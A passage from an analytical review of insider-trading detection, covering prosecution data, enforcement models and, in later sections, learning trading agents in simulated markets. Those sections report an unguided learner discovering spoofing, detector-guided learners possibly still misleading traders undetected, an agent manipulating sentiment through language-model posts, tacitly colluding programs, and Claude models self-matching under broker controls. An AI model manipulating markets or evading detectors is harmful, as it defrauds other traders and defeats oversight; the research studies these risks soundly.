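
In the hours before an exposed announcement, trading volume, volatility and the effective spread were higher than usual. Order imbalance, Amihud's ratio, price impact and Kyle's lambda didn't detect the trading. The price already reflected about 15% of the earnings surprise when the news came out. Professional traders with no access to the stolen releases seem to have traded in the same direction, which would have amplified the price movement. In the published version, Akey and colleagues (2022) added that the hackers used the wording of the releases as well as the numbers.

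### Where the results conflict

The three studies of illegal trading disagree about almost every measure, including the one that did best in Ahern's tests.

| Measure in the stock market | Kacperczyk and Pagnotta | Ahern, short-lived information | Akey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread | Lower | Higher, but robust only in the 2020 version | Higher |
| Absolute order imbalance | Lower | Higher in both versions | No clear rise |
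| Kyle's lambda | No clear rise | Higher, but not robust | No clear rise |
| Amihud's ratio | Lower | Higher, but not robust | No clear rise |
| Volume | No clear rise | Higher (all events) | Higher |

Time pressure explains some of the difference in spreads. The hackers had to trade within hours, and market makers widened the spread, as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts. Most of the insiders in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample had more time, and the spread narrowed.

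But time pressure can't explain everything. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested insiders who received a tip no more than three days before the news, and illiquidity was still lower when these insiders traded. Ahern found the opposite. Earnings news may explain the difference. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's main sample leaves out trades in the last three days before a scheduled announcement, such as quarterly earnings, and if they did the same in this test, it contained hardly any earnings news. Ahern's urgent events included many earnings announcements, and the hackers' trades that Akey and colleagues studied were all ahead of earnings. The effect may also depend on company size, since Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found the fall in illiquidity mainly among smaller companies.

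Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Trading ahead of barbarians’ arrival at the gate*, a more recent article in the *Review of Finance*, accepts that activists can hide their purchases by buying when the market is liquid. It argues that executives at the target company can still profit from unusual trading patterns because they know the company well enough to interpret them. If so, the order data contain traces of informed trading that the standard measures miss, but a regulator wouldn't have the executives' knowledge to interpret them.

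In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) attribute the conflicting results to how insider trading cases come to light.

### Why prosecuted cases mislead

An example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose insiders make 1,000 trades that have no effect on prices, and unusual price jumps occur on 10% of days. By chance, 100 of the trades fall on days with a jump. Regulators look hardest at price jumps, so they catch 60% of those 100 trades but only 10% of the other 900. That produces 60 cases with a jump and 90 without. A researcher who studied these 150 cases would find jumps in 40% of them, four times the normal rate, and might conclude that insiders move prices a great deal.

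To check for this, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared 37 cases from the SEC's whistleblower program, which pays people for useful tips, with 129 others. The measures behaved much the same in both groups, except for two of the nine stock measures and one that combined stock and option volume. But with only 37 whistleblower cases, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. It also provides no evidence about insiders whom neither market data nor a tipster exposed.

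### Estimating how many go unpunished

Patel and Putniņš tried to estimate the number of undetected insider trading cases with detection-controlled estimation, which economists had applied to tax evasion and safety violations at nuclear power plants. They collected 453 US prosecutions over news from 1996 to 2016 (by coincidence the same number of cases as in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample). Of these, 365 concerned takeovers and 88 concerned earnings announcements. They also gathered data on 6,347 takeovers and 162,589 earnings announcements that led to no prosecution.

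If no one was prosecuted for trading before an announcement, there may have been no illegal trading, or an insider may have traded without being caught. The model therefore separates the probability that someone traded illegally before the announcement (V) from the probability that the authorities detected and prosecuted the illegal trading if it occurred (D). The probability of a prosecution is V × D.

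Prosecutions followed 5.4% of the takeovers. That alone can't separate V from D, because insider trading in 54% of takeovers with one case in ten prosecuted would give the same figure as insider trading in 10.8% with half prosecuted. To tell such possibilities apart, the researchers let V and D vary from one announcement to the next and assumed that some factors affect only one of them:

- The stock's usual liquidity and the size of the price reaction to the news affect only V, because they make insider trading easier or more profitable.
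- Unusual returns and volume the day before the announcement, the regulators' budgets and the number of prosecutions in the following year affect only D.
- Company size, industry and a few other factors may affect both.

In the model, a higher rate of prosecutions after valuable news is attributed to more insider trading, and a higher rate after unusual volume is attributed to better detection. The effects are then estimated by finding the combination that makes the actual pattern of prosecutions most probable.

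Patel and Putniņš estimated that insider trading preceded 19.8% of takeovers (95% confidence interval 16% to 23%) and 5.1% of earnings announcements (3% to 9%). The authorities detected and prosecuted about 14% of the cases of each kind. The recall of their surveillance systems could be higher, because the systems might flag many illegal trades that prosecutors then can't prove were illegal.

### How far to trust the estimates

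The weakest assumption is that volume and returns before the announcement affect only detection. Patel and Putniņš defend it by noting that insiders decide to trade before anyone can see the full pattern of prices and volumes. But their trades then become part of that pattern, so high volume should raise the estimated chance that an insider was present, as well as the chance that somebody noticed. Because the model rules out the first effect, it probably overstates how sensitive detection is to volume.

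The model also treats every prosecution as correct, although many defendants settle without a trial. This is probably a minor problem because regulators tend to bring only cases they expect to win.

A more serious problem is that the estimates don't match the number of prosecutions. For takeovers, multiplying the estimated violation rate (V) of 19.8% by the detection rate (D) of 13.8% gives a prosecution rate of 2.7%, half the actual rate of 5.4%. (Patel and Putniņš put the model's figure at 3–4%, perhaps because they averaged V × D over individual announcements.) For earnings announcements, 5.1% × 14.3% gives 0.7%, but prosecutions followed only 88 of 162,677 announcements, or 0.05%. The model's rate is about 13 times the actual one, though Patel and Putniņš call the two close because both are below 1%.

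Their sampling may be responsible. To keep the computation manageable, they estimated the model on smaller sets of announcements in which 10% had led to a prosecution. That is about twice the true share for takeovers and almost 200 times the true share for earnings announcements. Overrepresenting prosecutions can inflate the estimated rates unless the researchers correct for it, and they don't describe a correction.

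If the detection rate for earnings announcements is 14%, the number of prosecutions implies that insider trading preceded about one announcement in 260, not one in 20. If one in 20 is right, the authorities prosecuted only about 1% of the cases. The data can't show which estimate is closer.

Patel and Putniņš offer two further checks, but neither helps much. First, the estimated yearly rates of insider trading correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with the SEC's number of informal inquiries, which could easily be chance with only 21 years of data. Second, they compared trading before announcements that the model rated more likely to involve insiders with trading before those it rated less likely. Takeovers rated more likely had smaller price rises in the five days before the news (2.8% against 4.6%) and much less unusual volume, which the researchers consider consistent with insiders choosing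 small companies. Earnings announcements rated more likely had more unusual volume. The researchers count both results as support, which makes the comparison a weak test of the model.

The estimate for takeovers is easier to believe. It can't be far below 5%, since the authorities prosecuted that many. It is also broadly in line with the work of Augustin and colleagues, who found abnormal option volume before about a quarter of US takeovers and couldn't find an innocent explanation for at least half of those cases. The figure of one in 20 for earnings announcements has no outside support.

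### What a flag is worth

With an estimate of how common insider trading is, an analyst can work out how often a flag will be right. Suppose a test has a recall of 50% and a false-alert rate of 10%, and that Patel and Putniņš's rates are correct. For every 1,000 announcements of each kind, the results would be:

| | Takeovers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| With insider trading | 200 | 50 |
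| Correct flags | 100 | 25 |
| False flags | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 56% | 21% |

More than half of the same test's flags are correct for takeovers, compared with about a fifth for earnings announcements. If insider trading precedes only one earnings announcement in 260, only about 2% of the flags for earnings announcements would be correct.

A flag multiplies the odds of insider trading by the recall divided by the false-alert rate, which here is 50/10, or five. For takeovers, the odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, and for earnings announcements from 1:19 to 5:19. For half its flags on earnings announcements to be correct, a test would need a recall 19 times its false-alert rate. With a recall of 50%, it could flag no more than about 2.6% of clean announcements.

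A recall of 50% is a high estimate for tests that use only public prices. In the earlier example of a stock with 2% daily volatility, an insider who lifted the price by 0.3% raised the chance of a flag from 10% to only 12%. If a test had a recall of 12% and a false-alert rate of 10%, about 23% of the takeovers it flagged would involve insider trading, compared with about 20% of takeovers picked at random.

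## Models of insiders who weigh the risk of being caught, 1998 to 2026

The tests against known illegal trades treat the insider's behavior as fixed. But insiders know that regulators look for unusual trading, and they can trade less to avoid being caught. In Kyle's model, an insider holds back only because buying pushes up the price. Since the late 1990s, economists have added the risk of prosecution to models like this and worked out how much an insider would trade and how much of a trace the trading would leave.

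### Investigations after unusual volume

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (1998), in *The Optimal Enforcement of Insider Trading Regulations*, looked for the enforcement policy that leaves investors best off. Insider trading leads market makers to quote worse prices to everyone, but investigations cost money, and in their model a tax on trading pays for them. Under the best policy, the regulator investigates only after large trading volumes, large price movements or both. Insiders caught making large trades get the maximum penalty, and those caught making small trades get none.

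Lower penalties for smaller illegal trades give an insider a reason to keep a trade small. If every illegal trade carried the maximum penalty, someone who had already decided to break the law would have less to lose by trading heavily.

The policy also affects which news insiders trade on. They trade most aggressively on news with an intermediate effect on the price, and don't trade when the effect would be modest or extreme. Extreme news moves the price so far that it triggers an investigation by itself, while modest news presumably isn't worth the risk. A regulator following this policy tolerates many small offenses to prevent large ones, so it doesn't aim for high recall.

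### Medium-sized trades

Some earlier evidence suggested that informed traders avoid very large orders. Barclay and Warner (1993), in *Stealth Trading and Volatility*, measured how much of a stock's price change came from small, medium and large trades. For each size, they added up the differences between each trade's price and the previous trade's price. Most trades on the New York Stock Exchange were small, but medium-sized trades accounted for most of the price change.

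According to Barclay and Warner's stealth trading hypothesis, informed traders avoid large orders because these could give them away, and small ones because trading costs mount up. Chakravarty (2001), in *Stealth-trading*, reports that trades of 500 to 9,999 shares produced 92.8% of the price change before the announcement in a sample of 108 takeover offers from 1981 to 1984. Chakravarty repeated the analysis with exchange records from late 1990 and early 1991 that identified the type of trader. In 97 stocks whose price had risen by at least 5%, medium-sized trades produced about 79% of the increase, and nearly all of that came from institutions.

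This evidence concerns informed trading in general, not insider trading specifically. It also doesn't show that anyone feared prosecution, because informed traders have reason to avoid large orders just to get a better price. Trade size is a much poorer clue now that software routinely splits institutions' orders into small pieces.

### Penalties in Kyle's model

To separate the two motives, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Becker Meets Kyle*, added an expected penalty to the insider's profit calculation. The regulator detects the trade with probability q and then imposes a fine of c times the square of the number of shares. With a single round of trading, an insider who buys x shares expects to make

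(v − p₀ − λx) × x − qcx²

and the best choice is x = (v − p₀) / 2(λ + qc). The expected penalty therefore has the same effect on the insider as extra price impact.

Take the earlier example of Kyle's model, in which an insider knows that a stock is worth $4 more than its price. Now suppose that there is a 15% chance of a fine, and that the fine for buying 100,000 shares would be $800,000. Solving the model again gives these results:

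| | No legal risk | With the expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Kyle's lambda, per share | $0.00001 | $0.000008 |
| Average price rise | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Expected trading profit | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| Expected fine | none | $120,000 |

Lambda falls because market makers expect smaller orders from insiders. The price rise shrinks by 60%, but the trading profit shrinks by only 20%, since the insider pays less for each share. Enforcement can therefore remove most of the evidence from the price while leaving the insider with most of the trading profit.

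Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's full model has two rounds of trading. As the penalty rises, the insider trades less in both rounds but does a larger share of the trading in the first, so the split between rounds becomes more even. The insider also trades more in the first round if the news might become public before the second.

In the published version, *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024), the regulator screens for abnormal order flow, so the chance of prosecution rises with the size of the trade. The model still predicts that when legal risk rises, insiders trade smaller amounts and relatively earlier.

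### What insiders did when the risk changed

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested these predictions on more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC cases, covering 1995 to 2018. They looked for events that changed the risk for some insiders more than for others.

In 2014, a US appeals court ruling, *United States v. Newman*, made it harder to convict people who trade on second-hand tips. It had less effect on people who had obtained the information directly. After the ruling, the dollar volume traded by people with second-hand tips rose by 31% of its standard deviation. The other event was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York known for pursuing insider traders. During that time, insiders in his district cut their trading relative to normal volume by 67%. They also acted on more valuable tips, which is consistent with weaker tips no longer being worth the risk. The timing of trades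 moved in the predicted direction in both tests, but the change was statistically significant only for the Newman ruling.

All these trades come from prosecuted cases, and a change in the law also changes which cases the SEC brings. After Newman, the SEC may have dropped weaker cases over second-hand tips and kept those with large trades, which would make insiders look bolder even if they behaved as before. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that selection has the opposite effect. If regulators screen for unusual volume, they will tend to catch insiders who ignore legal risk, so the sample understates how strongly insiders in general respond to that risk. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that even insiders referred to the SEC by exchanges, brokers and FINRA responded to both events.

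The 2019 paper has some evidence about insiders whom surveillance missed. After the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 strengthened enforcement, insiders exposed by whistleblowers cut their trades more sharply than those found in other ways. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta suggest that the insiders exposed by whistleblowers were more sophisticated. If so, the insiders who respond most to surveillance are also the hardest to find in market data.

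### Insiders' share of trading volume

Ma and colleagues suggest that insiders may have become more careful after 2000 in response to tougher enforcement. They cite data that the economist Lisa Meulbroek collected on 320 people charged by the SEC in the 1980s, in which the median insider accounted for 11.3% of a stock's volume on the day of the trade. In Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's data for 1995 to 2018, which they also cite, the median was 2.6%.

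The two medians have different denominators. Meulbroek divided by the stock's volume on the day itself, and Kacperczyk and Pagnotta divided by its average daily volume over the previous calendar year. The 2019 paper, which used whichever of an insider's stock or option trades was larger relative to normal volume, reported a median of 7%.

Insiders' average share of same-day volume shows no decline. It was about 8% in the 1980s data and 10.8% of stock volume in the 1995–2015 sample. A few very large trades can dominate an average, so the typical trade may still have become smaller.

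Both samples also contain only people who were prosecuted. Suppose insiders' trades ranged from 1% to 20% of daily volume in both periods, but regulators in the 1980s noticed only those above 5%. If better records and whistleblowers later exposed the smaller trades too, the median share among prosecuted cases would fall even though insiders behaved the same way.

### Hiding in a large crowd

Kyle's model treats all liquidity traders as a single block. In *Wealth or Stealth?*, Ma and colleagues model them as N separate people who each place an independent order. Their purchases and sales largely cancel out, so their net order grows only with the square root of N. If 10,000 people each buy or sell 100 shares, their net order will typically be around 10,000 shares, out of a million ordered.

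One insider knows the stock's true value and trades once. If the insider trades z shares, the chance of prosecution is

1 − exp(−hazard)

where the hazard is zero for someone who doesn't trade and rises with z. A hazard of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of prosecution, and a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance, so even a huge trade never makes prosecution certain.

The crowd can also hide the insider from investigators. In the model, the hazard depends on z/N^β, where N is the size of the crowd. If β is zero, the crowd's size has no effect on the hazard. The larger β is, the better a big crowd hides the insider.

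Ma and colleagues proved that the insider's trade grows in proportion to N^γ, where N is the number of ordinary traders and γ is what they call the stealth index. If γ is 0, the insider trades about as much as one ordinary trader, and if it is 1/2, about as much as the whole crowd's net order. When penalties depend only on the illegal profit, γ equals β, up to 1/2. When criminal penalties grow faster than the size of the trade, γ is lower.

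If γ is below 1/2, the insider's order becomes a negligible part of total order flow as the crowd grows. Market makers can learn nothing from it, so the price stays at its public value and only the risk of prosecution limits the trade. If the stock is worth g dollars more than its price, and a convicted insider pays χ times the profit (including giving up the profit itself), the expected gain is

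g × z × (1 − χ × chance of prosecution)

The value of the information, g, multiplies everything else, so it doesn't affect the best choice of z. A tip worth $10 a share leads to the same trade as one worth 10 cents. This prediction seems to be wrong, since Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that the value of the information did influence how real insiders traded. In the version with criminal penalties, g does affect the best choice of z.

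When Ma and colleagues let the hazard rise with the square of the trade, an insider who would have to pay three times the profit accepts a 12% chance of prosecution. This is close to Patel and Putniņš's estimates of how often the authorities detect and prosecute insider trading, which Ma and colleagues treat as support for their choice of hazard. But the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. The chance rises to about 18% if the insider pays twice the profit and 39% if the insider only gives the profit back. In Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's cases, the median penalty was $160,000 and the median profit about $95,000, a ratio of 1.7, so a penalty of twice the profit is probably more realistic than three times.

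### Why the price trace disappears

Whether the insider's price impact vanishes depends on how regulators find and punish insiders. If regulators react only to unusual total order flow, β is 1/2. With profit-based penalties, γ is then also 1/2, so the insider's trades are comparable in size to the crowd's net order and move the price. γ is below 1/2 only if investigators can use account records or tips to spot trades far smaller than the crowd's net order, or if criminal penalties are severe enough to keep the insider's trades well below that size.

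In this theory, insiders leave almost no trace in prices because the threat of prosecution keeps their trades small. Event studies and Kyle's lambda would show very little, but surveillance would still be limiting insiders' trading and therefore their profits. That could explain why the UK's market cleanliness statistic fell after 2009, even if there were as many insiders as before.

Ma and colleagues also estimated how well insiders are hidden in practice, but these estimates are much less convincing than the theorem. They assumed that an ordinary trader's order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. For the 1980s, they found that the insider's trade was roughly 17 times that standard deviation and one-thirteenth of the crowd's net order. For 1995 to 2018, the median insider traded 4,900 shares, and the fitted model implies that the crowd's net order was typically about 330,000 shares.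 If the stock were worth $4 more than its price, such an insider would raise the price by less than a tenth of a cent.

However, 330,000 shares is far more than the stock's normal volume, which was about 190,000 shares a day in the same data. A net order can't exceed total volume on any day, so its typical size shouldn't exceed typical volume. The problem seems to come from a measure of how much volume varied across the 1980s data, which mixes stocks with very different volumes.

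If every ordinary order were for 1,000 shares, about 184 of them would make up the day's volume, and the crowd's net order would typically be about 13,500 shares. The insider's 4,900 shares would then raise the price by more than 40 cents of the $4. By the same calculation for the 1980s, the insider's average trade would be about as large as the crowd's net order, which would hardly hide it.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that illegal insider trades affected daily prices. By the time the insiders stopped trading, the price had on average moved up to 40% of the way to its value after the news. Price impact can almost vanish in theory, but there is no good evidence that this has happened in real markets.

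### Surveillance while the insider is trading

In Ma and colleagues' model, the insider trades once and may be prosecuted afterwards. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models an insider who trades continuously until a fixed announcement date, while regulators watch throughout. The risk of prosecution at each moment depends on how fast the insider is trading. Prosecution ends the trading, makes the information public, takes away the profit and adds penalties. Qiao and Xia solve the model for a very large crowd of traders, where the insider's trades don't move the price.

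The timing of the trades depends on how regulators detect and punish them. If the chance of being caught at any moment is proportional to the speed of trading, and criminal penalties rise faster than that speed, the insider trades faster and faster as the announcement approaches. Qiao and Xia attribute this to the legal risk falling as the time left for detection runs out. In one version of the model, the speed doubles each time the remaining time falls to an eighth of its previous value, so it rises without limit, although the total number of shares traded stays finite.

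If regulators are worse at noticing small trades and punish large ones more heavily, the insider may trade at a constant speed. If penalties depend only on profit and the risk of being caught at any moment is proportional to trading speed, only the total amount traded matters. The insider can then spread that total over the period in any way, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Qiao and Xia conclude that criminal penalties are needed to restrain the timing of insider trading as well as its amount.

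The available evidence fits steady trading better than a late rush. Among the insiders in the 2019 sample who traded on more than one date, the median insider traded half of their dollar volume in the first half of the trading period. But under a model in which detection happens during trading, the sample leaves out everyone who reached the announcement and was never caught.

Qiao and Xia also conclude that raising penalties doesn't make up for weaker scrutiny. In their model, the hazard of a small trade is proportional to its size raised to a power η. If η is 2, halving a trade cuts the hazard to a quarter, and if η is 12, to 1/4,096. A high η therefore describes a regulator that hardly notices small trades. The formula for the case with constant trading implies the following, if criminal penalties rise with the square of the trading speed:

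- When η is 2, tripling the penalties cuts the insider's trading by 31%.
- When η is 12, tripling them cuts it by only 8%.
- If penalties stay at the tripled level while η rises from 2 to 12, the insider trades 28% more.

This only partly supports their conclusion. Higher penalties always reduce trading somewhat, and in the same example, raising η from 2 to 12 while keeping penalties at their original level reduces trading by 4%. In this version of the model, penalties fall more heavily on the largest trades as η rises, so the effect of weaker scrutiny can't be separated from the effect of a different penalty.

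### One rational insider who fears a known risk

These models have a single insider, but the 453 cases in the 2019 sample involved 1,079 traders, more than two per case. If five people receive the same tip and each makes a trade small enough to escape notice, their combined buying may still show up in prices. Each might also rush to trade before the others push the price up, which would make them more visible. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found no clear sign of such a rush, since the number of traders in a case was not significantly related to how long they waited before trading.

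The insider in the models also calculates perfectly. Real insiders behave roughly as predicted on average, but about a fifth of those in the 2019 sample traded on only one day, whereas insiders in the models usually spread their trades out. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta note that trading on a single day can be rational if the news might come out early.

The assumption that insiders know the hazard is stronger. Regulators keep their detection methods secret, so insiders have to guess how the chance of prosecution changes with the size of a trade. Their guesses seem to depend on what is in the news. In the 2019 paper, insiders traded more cautiously when more people were searching Google for "illegal insider trading", even though searches don't change the real chance of getting caught. Insiders will trade more than the models predict if they underestimate the hazard, and less if they overestimate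 it.

Finally, the models assume that the insider cares about punishment. They convert fines and prison into a dollar amount and subtract it from the profit. Software might ignore that amount if nothing in its objective reflects a penalty, and the models would then reduce to Kyle's, in which only price impact limits the trade. The trader would buy on the scale of the uninformed traders' combined net order, which would make the trading easier to detect with measures based on prices and order flow.

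## Learning agents and detectors in simulated markets, 2015 to 2026

Insiders in economic models know the best strategy from the start, but a trading program may have to find one by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the program estimates the reward, such as profit, from each action in each situation, and updates that estimate after each reward it receives. Over many rounds, it makes fewer random choices and more often picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

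Much of the research on what trading agents learn in simulated markets is about spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Spoofing takes place entirely in the order book, so a simulator can reproduce it and a detector can look for it there.

### Why spoofing pays in a 2015 model

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when spoofing would be a profit-seeking trader's best choice. In their model, a trader tries to build up holdings of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The model represents this as moving across a small grid in which each square is a level of growth. One square is blocked because too few people are trading one of the contracts. An honest trader has to go around it, but a spoofer can unblock it by placing false orders that draw other traders in. From one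 starting square, the spoofer reaches the target in two steps, compared with four for the honest trader.

When honest and manipulative steps cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. Raising the cost of a manipulative step from 1 unit to 4.53, to represent a fine, left only honest actions among the best. Some manipulative actions remained among the best even when spoofing was made to fail half the time or nine times out of ten.

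In this model, the agent is fined for every manipulative step. If regulators caught only one step in ten, the fine would have to be about 35 units to have the same average effect.

The researchers gave the computer all the rules of the grid and had it calculate the best action for each square, so no program learned by trial and error, despite the paper's title. The result shows that spoofing can be the best strategy if it works and goes unpunished, but it doesn't show that a program would discover it.

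### A program that discovers spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a trading program would learn to spoof. The program traded one stock in a simulated market with 1,010 other programs, ten of which predicted prices from the order book and could therefore be deceived. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing.

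Byrd first built a detector. A hand-written spoofing script traded in the market, and Byrd cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. Byrd then trained neural networks to recognize the script's sequences from the order of buying, selling and canceling. The chosen network gives each sequence a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). It misclassified 37 of about 522,000 test sequences.

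Byrd then used this score to steer the learner away from spoofing, in two ways. The first reduced the reward for a profitable trade:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $100. The second method left the reward unchanged but made the learner less likely to choose any action that would raise the score. The table compares these two guided learners with an unguided one, a restricted one that could only buy, sell or wait, and two fixed scripts.

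| Trader | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily loss of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest script | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Spoofing script | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unguided learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Guided by adjusted reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Guided by choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

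The unguided learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and its detector score was close to the spoofing script's. Byrd concluded that the unguided learner had discovered spoofing by itself. The design made this fairly easy, because the learner's six available actions included every step the spoofing script used.

Byrd also concluded that the guided learners stayed profitable without spoofing, but the last column of the table gives a reason to doubt this. The order-book traders lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day against a guided learner, compared with less than $2,000 against an honest trader. The guided learners may have found legitimate ways to profit from a larger set of actions, or they may have kept misleading the order-book traders in ways the detector had never encountered.

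The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Byrd counts behavior as spoofing only if the detector gives it a high score. A second detector not used in training could help. Byrd does warn that this kind of guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes".

Manipulation can also extend beyond the order book. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd gave a learning agent control of a small language model that wrote social media posts. Another simulated trader used these posts to judge the mood of the market, and the agent increased its reward by manipulating their sentiment. Order records of such a scheme would include the trades but not the posts.

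### Informed traders that learn to hold back

In another line of research, the learners have private information. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market based on Kyle's model, but with two or more speculators who know the asset's true value. The speculators trade a new asset in every round. Some other investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. The market maker tries to set accurate prices and avoid holding a large inventory.

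Each speculator is a separate program. Its inputs are the value of the current asset and the price and value of the previous one, and it chooses among 15 order sizes. After each round, it updates its estimate for the choice it made:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The programs can't communicate, and each receives a reward only for its own profit.

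Two competing insiders together trade more than a single insider. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, a stock is worth $4 more than its price, and every 100,000 shares of net buying raise the price by $1. A single insider buys 200,000 shares. Two competing insiders buy about 133,000 each, because each ignores how their own buying raises the price the other pays. If they formed a cartel, they would buy 100,000 each and earn more.

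With little liquidity trading, the programs earned about 75% of the extra profit a cartel would make. The middle column below applies that share to the example, with the same price impact throughout.

| | Competing | Like the programs | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought by both | 267,000 | 233,000 | 200,000 |
| Average price rise | $2.67 | $2.33 | $2.00 |
| Combined profit | $356,000 | $389,000 | $400,000 |

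Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs came to hold back. The first occurs when prices are a reliable guide to how much the speculators traded:

1. Early on, the programs choose at random. Large orders pay best against opponents who behave this way, so the programs learn to place them.
2. Once they all place large orders, they drive the price close to the asset's value, and the estimated payoff from large orders falls.
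3. Occasional experiments reveal that smaller orders pay better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. The programs all learn this, so moderate price moves become the norm.
4. After a big price move, large orders still pay best. If one program trades too much, the others therefore respond with large orders, which reduces everyone's profit.

The fourth step works like a punishment that deters the programs from deviating. To test this, the researchers shocked the price after training. A tiny shock had no effect, but larger ones caused about two rounds of heavier trading. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

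Dou and colleagues call the second mechanism "artificial stupidity". If a program places a large buy order when liquidity traders also happen to be buying heavily, it pays a high price, loses money and sharply lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are. It then rarely places another, so the estimate stays too low. If the liquidity traders happen to be selling instead, the program makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it keeps placing large orders until the estimate comes back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs gradually shift towards small orders.

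In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the second mechanism, in which each program is simply learning badly, but for surveillance the effect on trading matters more than the name. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level that a trader could briefly increase at the others' expense.

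### What holding back does to order-flow measures

When informed traders buy less, the price reveals less of what they know. In the example, it moves 58% of the way to the true value instead of 67%. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of liquidity traders' orders. This ratio would fall by about 23%. An event study would find a smaller price rise before the news, and the order imbalance would be smaller too.

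This is a modest change compared with the effect of the expected fine in the earlier example, which cut the price rise by 60%.

Kyle's lambda might not reflect the change. In the researchers' formulas, when the market has many price-sensitive investors, price impact depends almost entirely on how strongly those investors respond to the price and hardly at all on the amount of informed trading. Dou and colleagues report that collusion reduces liquidity, but they measure liquidity by how much the market maker's inventory changes when liquidity traders place orders.

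The first mechanism also requires conditions very unlike those of a typical insider trading case. In the simulations with little liquidity trading, the formulas imply that the speculators' combined orders were typically about 3,000 times as large as the liquidity traders'. Insiders in real cases usually account for only a small part of a stock's trading, so an insider would have little hope of inferring another's trades from the price.

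The learning bias is more relevant because it also appears when the market maker sets prices much as in Kyle's original model. This suggests that a program could learn to trade in small amounts, even with no penalty for being caught, because random losses discourage it from making larger trades. Dou and colleagues always simulated at least two speculators, but the same bias should affect one program trading alone.

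Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a follow-up study with Dou and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, in which the trading programs can plan several steps ahead. When an asset's value rises, they buy together to push its price too high, then sell to investors who follow price trends. Unlike holding back, this makes prices more volatile and should be easier to detect in market data.

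Goldstein argues that such experiments are a credible guide to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But an agent's behavior also depends on the market it learned in, and the simulated market may be inaccurate. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers can't check this with market data, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

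### TradeGauntlet: blocking an order and detecting a pattern

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests the controls that a broker might put around a trading agent. Its simulator matches orders for a single asset and follows one account. The rest of the market consists of simple background orders, normally ten lots (units of trading) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices. Every test is repeatable, so the researchers could run the same market with and without a given control.

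In most of the tests, an account's own orders can move the price. The simulator calculates the imbalance between all the waiting buy orders, B, and sell orders, A:

imbalance = (B − A) / (B + A)

If each side has 30 lots and the account adds 20 on the buying side, the imbalance is 20/80, or 0.25, and the price becomes more likely to rise. The researchers estimated the strength of this effect from trading in five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. They also ran stress tests with stronger, invented versions of the effect.

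The simulator has two kinds of control. A gate checks each order before it reaches the market and can reject it. A detector examines the record afterwards and raises an alert if it finds any of four suspicious patterns. Three resemble spoofing, and the fourth is a self-match, in which an account trades with its own order. Self-matches can give a false impression of activity, but they can also happen by accident when an agent places an order without accounting for an earlier one.

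Nandi and colleagues ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, both language models from Anthropic. In each 12-minute session, the model received an update every minute and replied with its orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

Only 15 sessions produced an alert, all of them self-matches by a model acting as a market maker without a gate. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 such sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. Neither model triggered any spoofing pattern, but neither had a reason to manipulate the market, since its task was legitimate and the prompt offered no reward for moving the price.

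The gates eliminated the self-matches but also interfered with legitimate trading. Sonnet completed about 15% less two-sided trading with the stricter gate. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many prices an account could quote at once, and only 16 would have matched the account's own orders. With the reminder, Haiku traded less, with no detectable fall in alerts.

### How a control can guarantee zero alerts

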